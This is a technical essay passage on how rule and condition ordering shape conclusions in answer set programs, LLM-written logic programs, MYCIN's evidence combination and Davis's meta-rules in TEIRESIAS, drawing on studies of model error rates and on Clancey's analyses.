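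In the warehouse example, the starting fact is p, the blocking rule is "if p, then q", and the shipping rule is "if p and not q, then s". The set {p, q} is stable because it contains q, so the test deletes the shipping rule, and the starting fact and blocking rule then give exactly p and q. The set {p, q, s}, which a forward-chaining interpreter reached when it tried the shipping rule first, fails because it also contains q, so the test deletes the shipping rule and nothing gives s. The set {p, s} fails because the blocking rule would add q. The program therefore has one answer set, {p, q}, regardless of rule order.

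The single-student rule also works with its goals in either order. A solver such as clingo first grounds the program, replacing variables with the names that occur in it, so it considers the rule once for Bill and once for Joe and leaves no variable unset. Clingo cannot ground a rule that is unsafe in UT Austin's sense, like "X is female if X is not male", and rejects the program, which is much more useful to someone checking it than a "no" given without warning. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) includes this rejection in a list of possible errors.

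Grounding can take a lot of time and memory, though. In a program about 200 people, a rule with three variables has up to eight million instances. Function symbols can make the number infinite, and grounding may then never finish. Even after grounding, the time needed to find an answer set can grow very quickly with the size of the program.

A program may also have several answer sets or none. The two rules "if not a, then b" and "if not b, then a" have two, {a} and {b}. Someone must then decide whether to believe only what holds in every answer set or anything that holds in at least one. If the solver prints only the first set it finds, the conclusions again depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice. The rule "if not p, then p" has no answer set, and adding it to another program leaves the whole program without one unless another rule supplies p. One bad rule can therefore remove every conclusion,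 and the solver gives little indication of where it is, whereas a Prolog programmer can follow the interpreter step by step to the clause that went wrong.

### Programs written by language models

Language models now write many of these programs and may make the same mistakes as human programmers. Researchers have counted the models' errors in several ways, but the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here include no separate count of errors caused by clause order or goal order. The closest measure is the number of time-outs.

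Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, asked models to turn logic problems into answer set programs, ran the programs in clingo and let the models revise them after seeing the output. On average across five models, revision raised the share of correct answers from 54.6% to 78.0%. For the four models trained to reason at length, Ishay and Lee sorted the failures on grid puzzles and unusual sudokus:

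| What went wrong with the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| It did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| It ran past the 80-second limit | 17 | 9 |
| It gave a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |
| It had no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| All failures | 610 | 258 |

Time-outs made up 2.8% of failures without revision and 3.5% with it. The count does not separate programs that would have finished in a few minutes from programs that would have run forever. It also probably understates how often the same models' programs would search endlessly in Prolog, because clingo does not loop on a left-recursive rule. Most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. Models judging their own results missed some of these. Of the results each model approved, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3.

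Recursion is hard for models even when order does not matter. *DatalogBench* (2026) tested six models on Datalog, a relative of Prolog that in its basic form has no function symbols. Datalog rules mean the same in any order, so the models did not have to choose one, as a Prolog programmer must. Given a description of the available relations but no example, the models scored between 67.8% and 85.1% on tasks without recursion and between 23.5% and 51.3% on tasks with it. Recursive tasks tended to have other difficulties too, but a gap of 27.8 points remained after an adjustment for program complexity. Many failures were trivial. In 885 programs, the only compile errors concerned helper relations that the model had used but not declared, and 534 of these programs were exactly right once the researchers filled in the declarations automatically. But on recursive tasks that needed no helper relations,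 more programs compiled and gave wrong results than failed to compile.

One way to avoid the traps is to ban the features that cause them and require a proof. Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026), in *Case study*, had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the first 33 exercises in Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems, a well-known set that contains 88 despite its name. They allowed negation as failure but no cut, and ran the tests with the occurs check on. For each exercise, Claude also had to prove properties of its program, including termination, in a form a proof checker could verify. It wrote 112 clauses and about 11,800 lines of proof.

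Its program for finding the last element of a list comes with a theorem that the search ends whenever the input is a list. If the input is an unset variable instead, the program can keep generating longer lists for ever. The proofs also covered correctness for some exercises, such as that a program for prime factors returns primes whose product is the original number, though Claude usually needed hints about what to prove. The harder exercises took several hours each. These are small textbook problems, and a hundred lines of proof per clause is a lot, but the model now does much of the work that used to make such proofs impractical.

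A readable Prolog program may still leave out the reasoning that produced an answer. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) trained a small model on school arithmetic problems and rewarded it in different ways. One version reached correct answers by reasoning in ordinary language and using Prolog only for the final calculation. Another wrote well-structured Prolog in 92.5% of cases but got fewer answers right. Someone auditing the first version's clauses would find a correct sum but little trace of how the model chose which numbers to add.

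## Rule order and condition order in MYCIN

MYCIN reasons backwards from a question, as Prolog does, but most of its medical rules give only partial evidence, so it combines the results of all the rules on a topic. Its builders could therefore leave the order of the rules largely arbitrary, but they had to order the conditions within each rule more carefully.

### How a consultation runs

Every MYCIN consultation starts from Rule 092 and consists of one attempt to apply it to the patient. Shortliffe calls it the goal rule in *Details of the Consultation System*. In an early version, its conditions are that some organism requires therapy and that MYCIN has considered other organisms that may be present but have not shown up in any culture. If both hold, MYCIN lists the drugs that might work and picks the best.

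MYCIN evaluates rules with two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, that call each other. MONITOR checks a rule's conditions in order and rejects the rule when one fails. If a condition depends on a fact that is not in memory, MONITOR calls FINDOUT. For a fact that a laboratory might have, FINDOUT prompts the physician first and tries the rules only if the physician doesn't know. For a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, FINDOUT tries the rules first. It passes each rule to MONITOR, which may then need further facts.

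For instance, to decide whether an organism requires therapy, MYCIN must determine whether it is causing significant disease. Under Rule 038, an organism cultured from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule infers where a culture came from, so the program prompts the user for this information.

FINDOUT deals with a whole topic at a time. If a condition requires the meningitis to be bacterial, FINDOUT tries all the rules about the type of meningitis, including those for viral and fungal types, before MONITOR tests the condition. FINDOUT records that it has dealt with the topic and does not return to it.

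MYCIN runs the rules on a topic in numeric order. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey notes that this is just the order in which people entered them. He studied the rules while building GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students, and first published his findings in 1983.

### Adding up the evidence

MYCIN gives each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An expert also assigns a certainty factor to each rule. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, the interpreter multiplies the lowest of their certainties by the rule's factor.

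Two rules about meningitis show how the evidence adds up:

| | Rule 535 | Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | The infection is meningitis | The infection is meningitis |
| Condition 2 | Only circumstantial evidence is available | Only circumstantial evidence is available |
| Condition 3 | The infection is bacterial | The infection is bacterial |
| Condition 4 | The patient is over 17 | The patient is receiving corticosteroids |
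| Condition 5 | The patient is an alcoholic | none |
| Support for E. coli | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both rules also support other organisms. Suppose that all the conditions hold with certainty for one patient. To combine two pieces of supporting evidence X and Y, MYCIN uses the formula:

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

The result for E. coli is 0.52 whether Rule 535 runs first (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) or Rule 543 does (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6).

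The two results agree because the formula can also be written as 1 − Z = (1 − X)(1 − Y). Each rule multiplies the remaining doubt by a fixed amount, here 0.8 and 0.6, which leaves 0.48. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order of the supporting rules doesn't affect the result, however many there are.

Evidence against a hypothesis needs more care. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN at first kept separate totals for and against each hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. In about 1977, Bill van Melle introduced a formula that needs only one running total. When X and Y have opposite signs, it gives:

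Z = (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

Suppose two rules support a hypothesis at 0.6 each and a third counts against it at 0.5. The table compares both methods with a simpler one that MYCIN did not use, which keeps a single total and subtracts negative evidence as it arrives:

| Method | Negative rule last | Negative rule second |
|---|---|---|
| Single total, plain subtraction | 0.34 | 0.64 |
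| Separate totals, subtracted at the end | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Formula from about 1977 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

MYCIN's old and new methods of combining evidence are both independent of rule order, but they give different answers. Under the old method, eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treats a hypothesis as known only if its certainty is above 0.2, so one rule could cancel all the others. The new formula gives about 0.99. The builders made the change partly because the old arithmetic had occasionally led to wrong conclusions. The new formula corrected these without changing any medical rule, so an auditor who had read only the rules could not have predicted the errors or their correction.

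### Why the formula is not enough

In the warehouse example, the program shipped the goods because it tested for a blocked account before the blocking rule had run. MYCIN could have had the same problem, since some of its rules also test for missing knowledge. Rule 037, for instance, requires that the organism's identity not be known with certainty.

MYCIN mostly prevents rule order from affecting its conclusions by gathering the evidence on a topic before it tests any condition about it. Suppose two rules each support E. coli with a certainty factor of 0.15. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.2, but together they give 0.2775. If MONITOR tested for E. coli after the first rule, the condition would fail. Because FINDOUT runs both rules before the test, the condition succeeds whichever rule runs first.

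When a physician changes an answer in MYCIN, the program deletes the old answer, discards all the conclusions it has drawn and starts again, using the other stored answers to avoid repeating questions. The timing of a correction therefore doesn't affect MYCIN's conclusions either, whereas in OPS5, editing an applicant's income record could change a loan decision by making that fact the newest.

The interpreter sometimes skips rules. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, it first looks for a "unity path", a chain of rules that leads from facts known with certainty to a conclusion that is also certain. If it finds one, it ignores the other rules on that topic. This saves work and spares the physician silly questions. It normally cannot change the result, because once X is 1, both formulas give 1 for any further evidence above −1.

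The newer formula divides zero by zero when it combines certainty factors of 1 and −1. If two rules contradict each other with complete certainty, MYCIN would presumably use the one it reaches first and ignore the other. Such a pair is a mistake in the knowledge base, but the order in which the rules were entered could determine whether the physician gets a right or wrong answer.

### Rule order and the questions

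*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* states that "rule ordering was not important". This refers to combining the evidence for a conclusion, where the arithmetic gives the same result in any order. A footnote adds that the arbitrary order often made the program's questions seem unfocused.

Clancey prints part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks nine questions in a row, about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. Nobody planned this order, though a physician might look for a line of thought behind it. MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholism has a lower number (535) than the rule about steroids (543).

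Physicians were annoyed when MYCIN did not ask basic questions first. Its builders therefore gave each kind of object, such as a culture or an organism, a short list of questions that MYCIN asks as soon as the object comes up. For a culture, these cover where it came from and when it was taken. MYCIN still asks the remaining questions in an arbitrary order.

This order could still affect the diagnosis by changing how the physician answers. A physician who loses patience and answers "unknown" to a question that deserved some thought gives MYCIN less evidence.

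### Screening conditions

When Clancey remarks that sometimes "clause order counts for everything", he means the order of the conditions within a rule. This does not contradict the builders, since Shortliffe had himself called that order "highly important". MONITOR stops at the first condition that fails, so the order determines which facts it looks for and which questions the physician has to answer.

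In Rule 535, the age test comes before the question about alcoholism. For a ten-year-old, the age test fails and MONITOR drops the rule. If the conditions were reversed, MYCIN could ask whether the child was an alcoholic and then discard the rule anyway. The diagnosis would be the same, but the physician would have good reason to doubt the program.

Clancey calls the age test a screening condition. Other rules check whether a complete blood count is available before checking the white-cell count, and check for surgery before neurosurgery. Nothing in the rules distinguishes a screening condition from a medical one. An auditor reading Rule 535 cannot tell whether the age cutoff of 17 is there because alcoholism has a different medical significance in teenagers or only to prevent an awkward question.

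The builders later reduced this dependence with a preview mechanism. Before MONITOR starts on a rule, it checks whether any of the rule's conditions are already known to be false. If the fourth condition has already failed, MYCIN doesn't need to ask about the first three. In van Melle's sample consultation, MYCIN's third question is the patient's age, so with the preview it would reject Rule 535 for a child wherever the age test stood in the rule. The order still matters when the screening fact isn't known yet, as with surgery and neurosurgery.

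To make the preview more useful, the builders had MYCIN apply a few rules forwards, as soon as the relevant facts came in. When a physician identifies an organism, for example, MYCIN immediately works out its shape and how it reacts to a laboratory stain. MYCIN can then use those facts to reject other rules during the preview.

### A plan that no rule states

Clancey calls the first three conditions of Rules 535 and 543 context conditions because they establish the situation in which each rule applies. They also determine the order in which MYCIN considers topics. "The infection is meningitis" comes before "the infection is bacterial", so the program considers meningitis first. Reversing these two conditions would not change the rule's logical meaning.

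In the goal rule, the conditions are hardly statements at all. Clancey gives a later version of Rule 092 with three:

1. Gather information about the patient's cultures and current therapy.
2. Determine whether the organisms growing in the cultures require therapy.
3. Consider circumstantial evidence for additional organisms that the therapy should cover.

If all three steps succeed, MYCIN determines the best therapy. The rule has the form "if A and B and C, then D", but Clancey describes it as more a procedure than a logical conjunction. An auditor could not confirm or refute "consider circumstantial evidence" by checking a medical textbook, and would instead have to ask whether these are the right steps in the right order.

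Clancey worked out the larger plan by drawing a tree of topics, starting from the goal rule and following the conditions of each rule to the rules that could establish them. He then listed the topics in the order in which MYCIN finishes them, which can differ from the order in which it starts them. For example, Rule 032 supports significant disease if an organism is not a contaminant, so MYCIN has to determine which organisms are contaminants before it can determine what is significant.

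The resulting plan has nine steps:

1. Is there an infection?
2. Is it bacteremia, cystitis or meningitis?
3. Are any cultures contaminated?
4. Do any good cultures show significant growth?
5. Is the organism's identity known?
6. Is there an infection?
7. Does the patient have meningitis?
8. Is it bacterial?
9. Which specific bacteria should the therapy cover?

Steps 1 to 5 come from the second condition of the goal rule and concern organisms found in the laboratory. Steps 6 to 9 come from the third condition and concern organisms that may be present without having shown up in a culture. Steps 6 and 7 repeat topics that MYCIN has already settled, so they take no further work.

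In both halves the program moves from the general to the specific. This is a sensible way to make a diagnosis, and Clancey thought it could be useful to students, though it was not a complete model of how physicians think. The plan results from the order of conditions in many rules and from an interpreter that finishes each topic before returning to the one that required it. Because the plan isn't written down in any rule, someone could disturb it by rearranging a few conditions without making any rule medically false.

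### Rules that have to wait

Some rules mention the same topic in their conditions and their conclusion. The builders called them self-referencing rules. Rule 086 is about aerobicity, an organism's ability to grow in the presence of oxygen:

- If the organism's aerobicity is not known, and the culture is more than two days old, there is evidence that the organism is an obligate aerobe (0.5) or facultative (0.5).

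A facultative organism can grow with or without oxygen. Rule 086 is a fallback for organisms that take a long time to grow. Its first condition tests whether the aerobicity is unknown, and because this is a test for missing information, the rule could go wrong in the same way as the shipping rule. Suppose another rule would establish, with a certainty of 0.6, that the organism is anaerobic and cannot grow in oxygen. If Rule 086 ran first, the aerobicity would still be unknown, so it would support the other two possibilities at 0.5 each, and the other rule would then add the third. If Rule 086 ran last, its first condition would fail and only the anaerobic conclusion would remain.

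FINDOUT therefore separates the self-referencing rules from the ordinary ones. It runs all the ordinary rules on the topic, marks the topic as done, and only then tries the self-referencing rules. Because of this delay, "not known" in Rule 086 means "still not known after every ordinary rule has run". The rule's medical correctness depends on the delay, although nothing in the rule specifies it.

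The builders also used self-referencing rules to avoid premature questions. Under Rule 040, a certain kind of skin lesion strongly supports *Pseudomonas* in a patient with a positive blood culture, but only if *Pseudomonas* is already a possibility. One of the experts had explained that he would ask about the lesions only if he already suspected that organism. The extra condition specifies when to ask about the lesions, although they would be evidence in any case.

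Shortliffe admits that if several self-referencing rules succeed on the same topic, their order may affect the final certainty. Suppose the ordinary rules have given a hypothesis a certainty of 0.5. Two self-referencing rules, with certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.4, require that hypothesis and add support for it. Their other conditions are certain.

If the 0.8 rule runs first, it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which raises the total to 0.7. The 0.4 rule then contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the final certainty is 0.784. In the opposite order, the total goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.792. The combining formula is the same in both orders, but the second rule's contribution depends on what the first added. If both rules used the original 0.5, as Clancey's later description suggests they did, the result would be 0.76 in either order.

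### Circular chains

Several rules can also form a loop. Suppose A is evidence about B, B about C, C about D, and D about A. To establish D, a simple backward-chaining program would look for C, then B, then A, and then D again, forever.

MYCIN keeps track of the topics it is working on and ignores any rule whose conditions mention one of them. If the program starts with D, it ignores the rule from D to A. If it starts with A, it ignores the rule from A to B. Shortliffe presents this as a way of using only the parts of the circle relevant to the patient.

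The method prevents endless loops, but condition order can apparently still change a conclusion. Shortliffe doesn't discuss the following case, but it follows from the procedures he describes. Suppose a fifth rule gives strong but not certain evidence for D from a laboratory result, and D is the only evidence about A.

If MYCIN takes up A first, it looks for D, finds it through the laboratory result, and uses it to support A. If it takes up D first, it reaches A before it has finished with D. It has to ignore the only rule about A, which depends on D, so it asks the physician, who doesn't know, and marks A as done. The laboratory result still supports D, but MYCIN does not return to A, so A stays unknown.

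A rule that requires both A and D would therefore succeed if it listed A first and fail if it listed D first, so the order would affect the diagnosis as well as the dialogue. How often this could have happened in practice depends on how many circular chains the medical rules contained, and Shortliffe gives no count.

### What the explanations left out

Whenever MYCIN asks a question, the physician can type WHY. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the program asks whether the patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The first WHY displays Rule 343, which concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY displays Rule 395, which concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third displays Rule 543, which uses steroids as evidence for E. coli and other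 organisms.

The explanation is useful because it shows how a single "no" can rule out steroids without a separate question, and it gives the physician three specific rules to dispute. The HOW command shows which rules or answers established a fact. After a consultation, the physician can also ask why MYCIN did not consider a particular possibility. The program may reply, for example, that it never tried a rule because it had already found one of the rule's conditions to be false.

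MYCIN answers questions about its reasoning using its rules and the record of the run. When a physician types WHY, MYCIN finds the rule that needs the fact it has asked for and reports what that rule would conclude. It can't explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because that decision is recorded only in the order of two conditions. It also can't explain the nine-step plan, because the programmers never stored it as a plan.

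The explanations also lack the medical reasons for the rules. For example, one rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. MYCIN can only repeat the rule, while a doctor who knows the reason can decide to break it if the infection might kill the child.

Clancey tested how much of each rule was about medicine by writing a program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program first removed the screening and context conditions, which left only one condition in the vast majority of rules. Rule 535, for example, has five conditions but reduces to a link between alcoholism and certain bacteria. When more than one condition remained, Clancey could always identify one as the main evidence and the others as restrictions on it. For instance, a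 rash might suggest a particular organism unless the patient has leukaemia, which could also explain the rash.

His finding helps explain why the MYCIN physicians could judge single rules so easily, because each rule usually contained one medical idea. It also shows that they needed little of the surrounding text to do so. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules into NEOMYCIN, a successor with a separately stated strategy, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the conditions were for.

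Clancey did not conclude that the rule format was a mistake. MYCIN solved problems well without a separate account of its strategy, and the simple format let its builders create and test it quickly. Writing the rules down also let people examine them and find what was missing.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) questioned the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge that he had relied on. A programmer can put an age test before a question about alcoholism, or write a separate rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN doesn't understand what alcoholism is in either case, so Clancey asked in what sense the second version, which looks more explicit, had made the rule's meaning clearer.

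This is a fair objection to the claim that the separate rule gives the program more understanding, but it matters less to someone checking the program. A reader can question the cutoff of 13 in a separate rule, and a programmer can change it in one place. If the relation exists only as the position of an age test in several rules, the reader first has to notice the pattern.

Clancey also regretted calling strategies "domain-independent", because the term had led some people to dismiss the idea of separating them from medical knowledge. He now preferred "domain-general", meaning that a strategy uses variables in place of a particular subject's terms. He still thought it important to separate the strategy from the medical facts and from the relations that connect those facts, such as which causes of a disease are common.

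However, he had become more aware of the drawbacks of making control explicit. NEOMYCIN had a rule to ask a general question before a specific one. If a programmer replaces this rule with one that lists the exact circumstances in which a doctor would do this, such as being in a hurry when the specific finding is rare, the program needs data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It also has to do more reasoning, and it may fail to apply the rule in a situation nobody thought to include.

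## Meta-rules that sort and discard other rules

MYCIN could try every rule on a topic because it had only about 500 rules. A larger program might have a hundred or more rules that bear on a single goal, too many to try one after another. Davis (1980) calls this point saturation and explains in *Meta-Rules* that almost every traditional way of running rules can reach it.

Davis thought it impractical to give each rule such specific conditions that only a few rules ever applied at once, because anyone adding a rule would have to compare it with all the existing ones, and the conditions would need revising whenever the knowledge base changed. He accepted that the program would find too many rules and added a stage between finding and running them, in which meta-rules sort the list and discard some of it. A meta-rule is a rule whose conclusion is about the use of other rules. Davis built this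 into TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts build and maintain systems like MYCIN.

### Choosing a stock

Davis illustrates the method with an investment adviser, which is really MYCIN with the words changed. E. coli became AT&T, and the infection became an investment. Three of its rules are:

- RULE027: if the client wants a long-term, low-risk investment and a recession is coming, Pacific Gas and Electric is a likely choice (0.7).
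- METARULE001: if the index of leading economic indicators has risen steadily for several months, and some rules mention a coming recession in their conditions, then each of those rules is likely (0.7) not to be useful.
- METARULE002: if the client is over 60, and some rules mention low risk and others high risk, then the low-risk rules should very likely (0.8) come first.

To choose a stock, the program goes through these steps:

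1. Collect all the rules that conclude which stock to buy.
2. Collect the meta-rules attached to that goal and run them on the list. They can give a rule a utility between −1 and 1, or require one group of rules to come before another.
3. Compute the transitive closure of these ordering constraints, which means adding every constraint that follows from the others. If A must precede B and B must precede C, then A must precede C.
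4. Delete every rule with a utility of −1.
5. Sort the rest. One rule goes before another if a constraint requires it or if its utility is higher.
6. Run the rules in the new order.

Suppose the index has been rising and the client is 40. METARULE001 gives RULE027 a utility of −0.7, which moves it towards the end of the list. Establishing that a recession is coming may take a lot of work, and a recession is unlikely while the index rises, so the program tries other rules first.

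For a client of 65, METARULE002 also applies, and it can conflict with METARULE001. RULE076 recommends Bally, a gambling stock, to people who want a high-risk, short-term investment. RULE027 mentions low risk, so METARULE002 puts it ahead of RULE076, but METARULE001 gives RULE027 a lower utility. Davis's sorting criterion joins its two tests with "or" and doesn't specify which takes priority. He lists the ordering constraints first, so presumably they do.

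Meta-rules also take some work to run, and one written to save effort can add a question to the dialogue. In Davis's sample consultation, the program asks about the trend of the index. When the user types WHY, the program displays METARULE001 as its reason for asking.

### Delay and deletion

A utility of −0.7 only delays a rule, whereas −1 removes it. We can see the difference by adding a rule that AT&T is a likely choice (0.5) for any long-term, low-risk investment. The client is 40 and wants such an investment. The index has been rising, but a recession is coming, and RULE027 starts at the top of the list.

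| METARULE001's conclusion about RULE027 | If the program tries every rule left | If it stops at the first recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pacific Gas 0.7, AT&T 0.5 | Pacific Gas |
| Probably not useful (0.7) | Pacific Gas 0.7, AT&T 0.5 | AT&T |
| Definitely not useful (1.0) | AT&T 0.5 | AT&T |

Delaying a rule makes no difference if the program tries every rule, because MYCIN's arithmetic gives the same certainties in any order. But if the program stops at its first recommendation, the delay changes which stock it recommends to the client. A delay could also change the recommendation if the program has a time limit. Davis designed meta-rules for programs that cannot try every rule, and in those programs a delay may change the conclusion.

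Reordering rules can also change the result of an exhaustive search if a rule tests for missing knowledge. Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* gives four meta-rules for MYCIN. One of them, METARULE003, requires rules that do not mention the current goal in their conditions to run before rules that do. MYCIN's Rule 086, the fallback for organisms whose response to oxygen is unknown, must wait for those other rules to give correct results. The FINDOUT procedure already imposed this order, but people reading the rules could not see it. METARULE003 makes the order visible, and it affects the correctness of Rule 086 as well as saving effort.

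The Lisp code printed under METARULE003 does not match the English. The code first looks for rules whose conclusions don't mention the current goal. Every rule on the list has a conclusion about the goal, so the code would find none and the meta-rule would never apply. MYCIN's software normally generated the English from the Lisp, so this is probably a misprint in the book. If the program contained the same mistake, a doctor who approved the English version would have no way of noticing.

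### Usefulness and validity

Davis stresses that a meta-rule judges whether another rule is likely to be useful, not whether it is valid. He wanted the program to put off RULE027 when the index had been rising, but still be able to return to it. Replacing METARULE001 with a condition in RULE027 that the index has not been rising would prevent this, because RULE027 would then fail whenever the index was rising, even if a recession was coming.

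His medical parallel is a ten-year-old with sudden stomach pains, nausea and vomiting, who might have acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children and laborious to diagnose. A physician would first consider more likely causes, such as appendicitis. If a programmer wrote this advice into the porphyria rule as a minimum age, the program could never use that rule to diagnose the disease in a child. Similarly, the age test in MYCIN's Rule 535 makes the rule ignore a 16-year-old's drinking.

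When a meta-rule concludes with certainty that other rules will not be useful, that conclusion works like a judgment that they are invalid. MYCIN's METARULE001 applies when a culture did not come from a sterile source. It concludes that rules whose conditions mention an earlier organism that may be the same as the current one are definitely (1.0) not going to be useful. Davis and Buchanan describe this as a prediction that the rules will probably fail. But Davis's algorithm deletes the rules because the conclusion is certain, and a deleted rule contributes no evidence even if all its conditions hold. The effect is the same as adding a condition about the culture to each of those rules. A doctor checking this meta-rule would need to treat it as a medical claim and ask whether any of the deleted rules could ever be right.

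### Choosing rules by what they mention

METARULE001 applies to all rules that mention a coming recession in their conditions, and does not refer to RULE027 by name. The program finds these rules by examining the rules themselves. Davis calls this content reference.

Each function used in conditions has a template that shows the order of its arguments. For the function SAME, the order is object, attribute, value. With this template, the program can pick out the attribute in each condition of RULE027 and find that one condition concerns a recession.

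If a term doesn't appear, the program can try to infer it. RULE042 recommends Wendy's, the restaurant chain, to someone who wants a short-term investment in a small food-service company. It contains nothing about risk. To decide whether it nevertheless concerns a high-risk investment, the program applies its ordinary rules about risk to the food industry:

- The industry employs many people on the minimum wage, so it is probably sensitive to inflation (0.6), which is some evidence of high risk (0.4). Together these give 0.24.
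- It depends on foodstuffs, whose prices fluctuate widely, which is stronger evidence of high risk (0.6).
- If the company's dividend has kept pace with inflation and never dropped sharply, it is probably stable (0.8), which counts against high risk (0.4). Together these give 0.32.

Davis doesn't work out the total, but by MYCIN's original arithmetic the supporting evidence comes to about 0.70, and subtracting 0.32 leaves 0.38. That is above MYCIN's usual threshold of 0.2, so RULE042 counts as a high-risk rule, and METARULE002 moves it back for clients over 60. If someone decided that fluctuating prices were weaker evidence of risk and lowered that 0.6 to 0.3, the total would drop to 0.15. RULE042 would no longer count as high-risk, and its place in the list could change even though nobody had edited it or the meta-rule.

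Content reference makes a growing knowledge base easier to maintain. If meta-rules listed other rules by name, a programmer who edited a rule would have to check whether each meta-rule should still name it. Anyone who wrote a new meta-rule would have to go through all the rules to decide which to list. With content reference, the program does both jobs. For example, to make the program try rules with three or fewer conditions first, a programmer writes a small function that counts conditions and a meta-rule that uses it, without changing the existing rules.

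For the same reason, a new rule can fall under an old meta-rule without anyone noticing, since both look sensible on their own. The function that searches for terms, MENTIONS, ignores negation. Suppose someone adds the rule "if the economy is not headed for a recession, a car manufacturer is a likely choice". This rule mentions a recession, so METARULE001 delays it whenever the index is rising, which is when it is most likely to apply. Davis acknowledges that MENTIONS does not distinguish a condition from its negation, but reports that this had not yet caused trouble because the existing meta-rules were uncomplicated.

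### Reasons that a reader can find

Davis's main argument for meta-rules is that the alternatives hide the programmer's intentions. For example, MYCIN's programmers at one time ordered some of its rule lists by hand so that certain rules would run first, but the lists did not record the reason for the order.

Numeric priorities have the same weakness. Suppose a programmer wants the rules in group A to run before those in group B, and gives them priorities of 6 and 5. During a run, something unrelated makes the group A rules less urgent, and the program lowers their priority to 4, so group B now runs first. The program has no record that group A was meant to run before group B, and after a few months the programmer may not remember either. The salience numbers in CLIPS could cause the same problem if a programmer changed one and forgot the other.

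A meta-rule states in one place the required order and when it applies. TEIRESIAS can also show the meta-rule to the user. If the user types HOW after seeing METARULE001, the program also reports that it used METARULE002 to put the high-risk rules after the low-risk ones. OPS5 can report which rule fired, but it has no stored statement about loans or customers that would explain why one rule took priority over another.

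Meta-rules can contradict one another. Suppose one meta-rule puts rules about electricity companies before rules about technology, another puts technology before food, and a third puts food before electricity. Step 3 of the algorithm then requires every group to precede every other group and itself, which no list can satisfy. Davis admits in a footnote that the system did not check for inconsistent orderings and "should someday be upgraded to do so". Without such a check, the result would presumably depend on the sorting routine and the original order of the list.

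TEIRESIAS could settle direct disagreements between meta-rules by using MYCIN's arithmetic to weigh their certainties. For example, one meta-rule might favour A before B with a certainty of 0.6, while another favours B before A with 0.4. Davis was not sure that numbers could settle every disagreement.

TEIRESIAS also left the conditions within each rule in their original order. Davis regarded this as a clear shortcoming because the program had no record of the reasons for that order. Much of MYCIN's diagnostic plan depended on the order of conditions, and the meta-rules could not make that part of the plan easier to see.

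### About a dozen meta-rules

The evidence that meta-rules helped in practice is thin. TEIRESIAS's builders fully specified only about a dozen during its entire development. MYCIN was still small enough to try all its relevant rules, and its developers cared more about correct diagnosis than efficiency. Davis wrote that the mechanism was somewhat like "a solution looking for a problem". He had no experience with a program large enough to need meta-rules, and had only simulated the investment adviser.

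The design also allowed meta-rules about meta-rules, with any number of levels. Nobody found an example of a second level, though Davis says they did not look very hard.

He does give an example of how much careful selection can reduce search. A chess program by Wilkins used knowledge of the game to find some moves by looking up to 19 turns ahead, counting both players' turns, while examining only 109 positions. Wilkins estimated that the best programs that relied mainly on fast search would have needed to examine about 100 trillion positions to find the same move. This is good evidence that knowledge can guide a search, but it doesn't show that experts could supply such knowledge as meta-rules for medicine or investment.

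### Clancey's objection

For pelvic abscesses, MYCIN's METARULE002 gives modest support (0.4) to trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that the meta-rule leaves out its justification, which combines a general principle (consider common causes first) with a medical fact (Enterobacteriaceae are more likely than gram-positive rods to cause pelvic infections). Another infection with different common causes would need its own meta-rule, so dozens of meta-rules could be based on the same principle without any of them including it.

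In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) called it inadequate to describe strategy only as an ordering of medical rules. Davis had already seen part of the problem. He found it "mildly unsettling" that his framework treated "try the rules with certainty 1.0 first", which would suit any subject, the same way as advice about high-risk stocks.

How much the missing reason matters depends on the reader's purpose. A specialist in infections could judge the pelvic abscess rule as it stands, because she would know why Enterobacteriaceae come first. Even without its reason, the rule is much more informative than MYCIN's usual order, which is largely arbitrary. But Clancey wanted to teach students, who would need the principle behind the rule to handle an infection that no meta-rule covered.

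### NEOMYCIN's tasks

Clancey and Reed Letsinger built NEOMYCIN to keep the principles separate from the medical facts. They got many of the principles from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett could explain how to think about a case without mentioning particular diseases. He told one student to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in", and warned another against leaving out important possibilities at the start.

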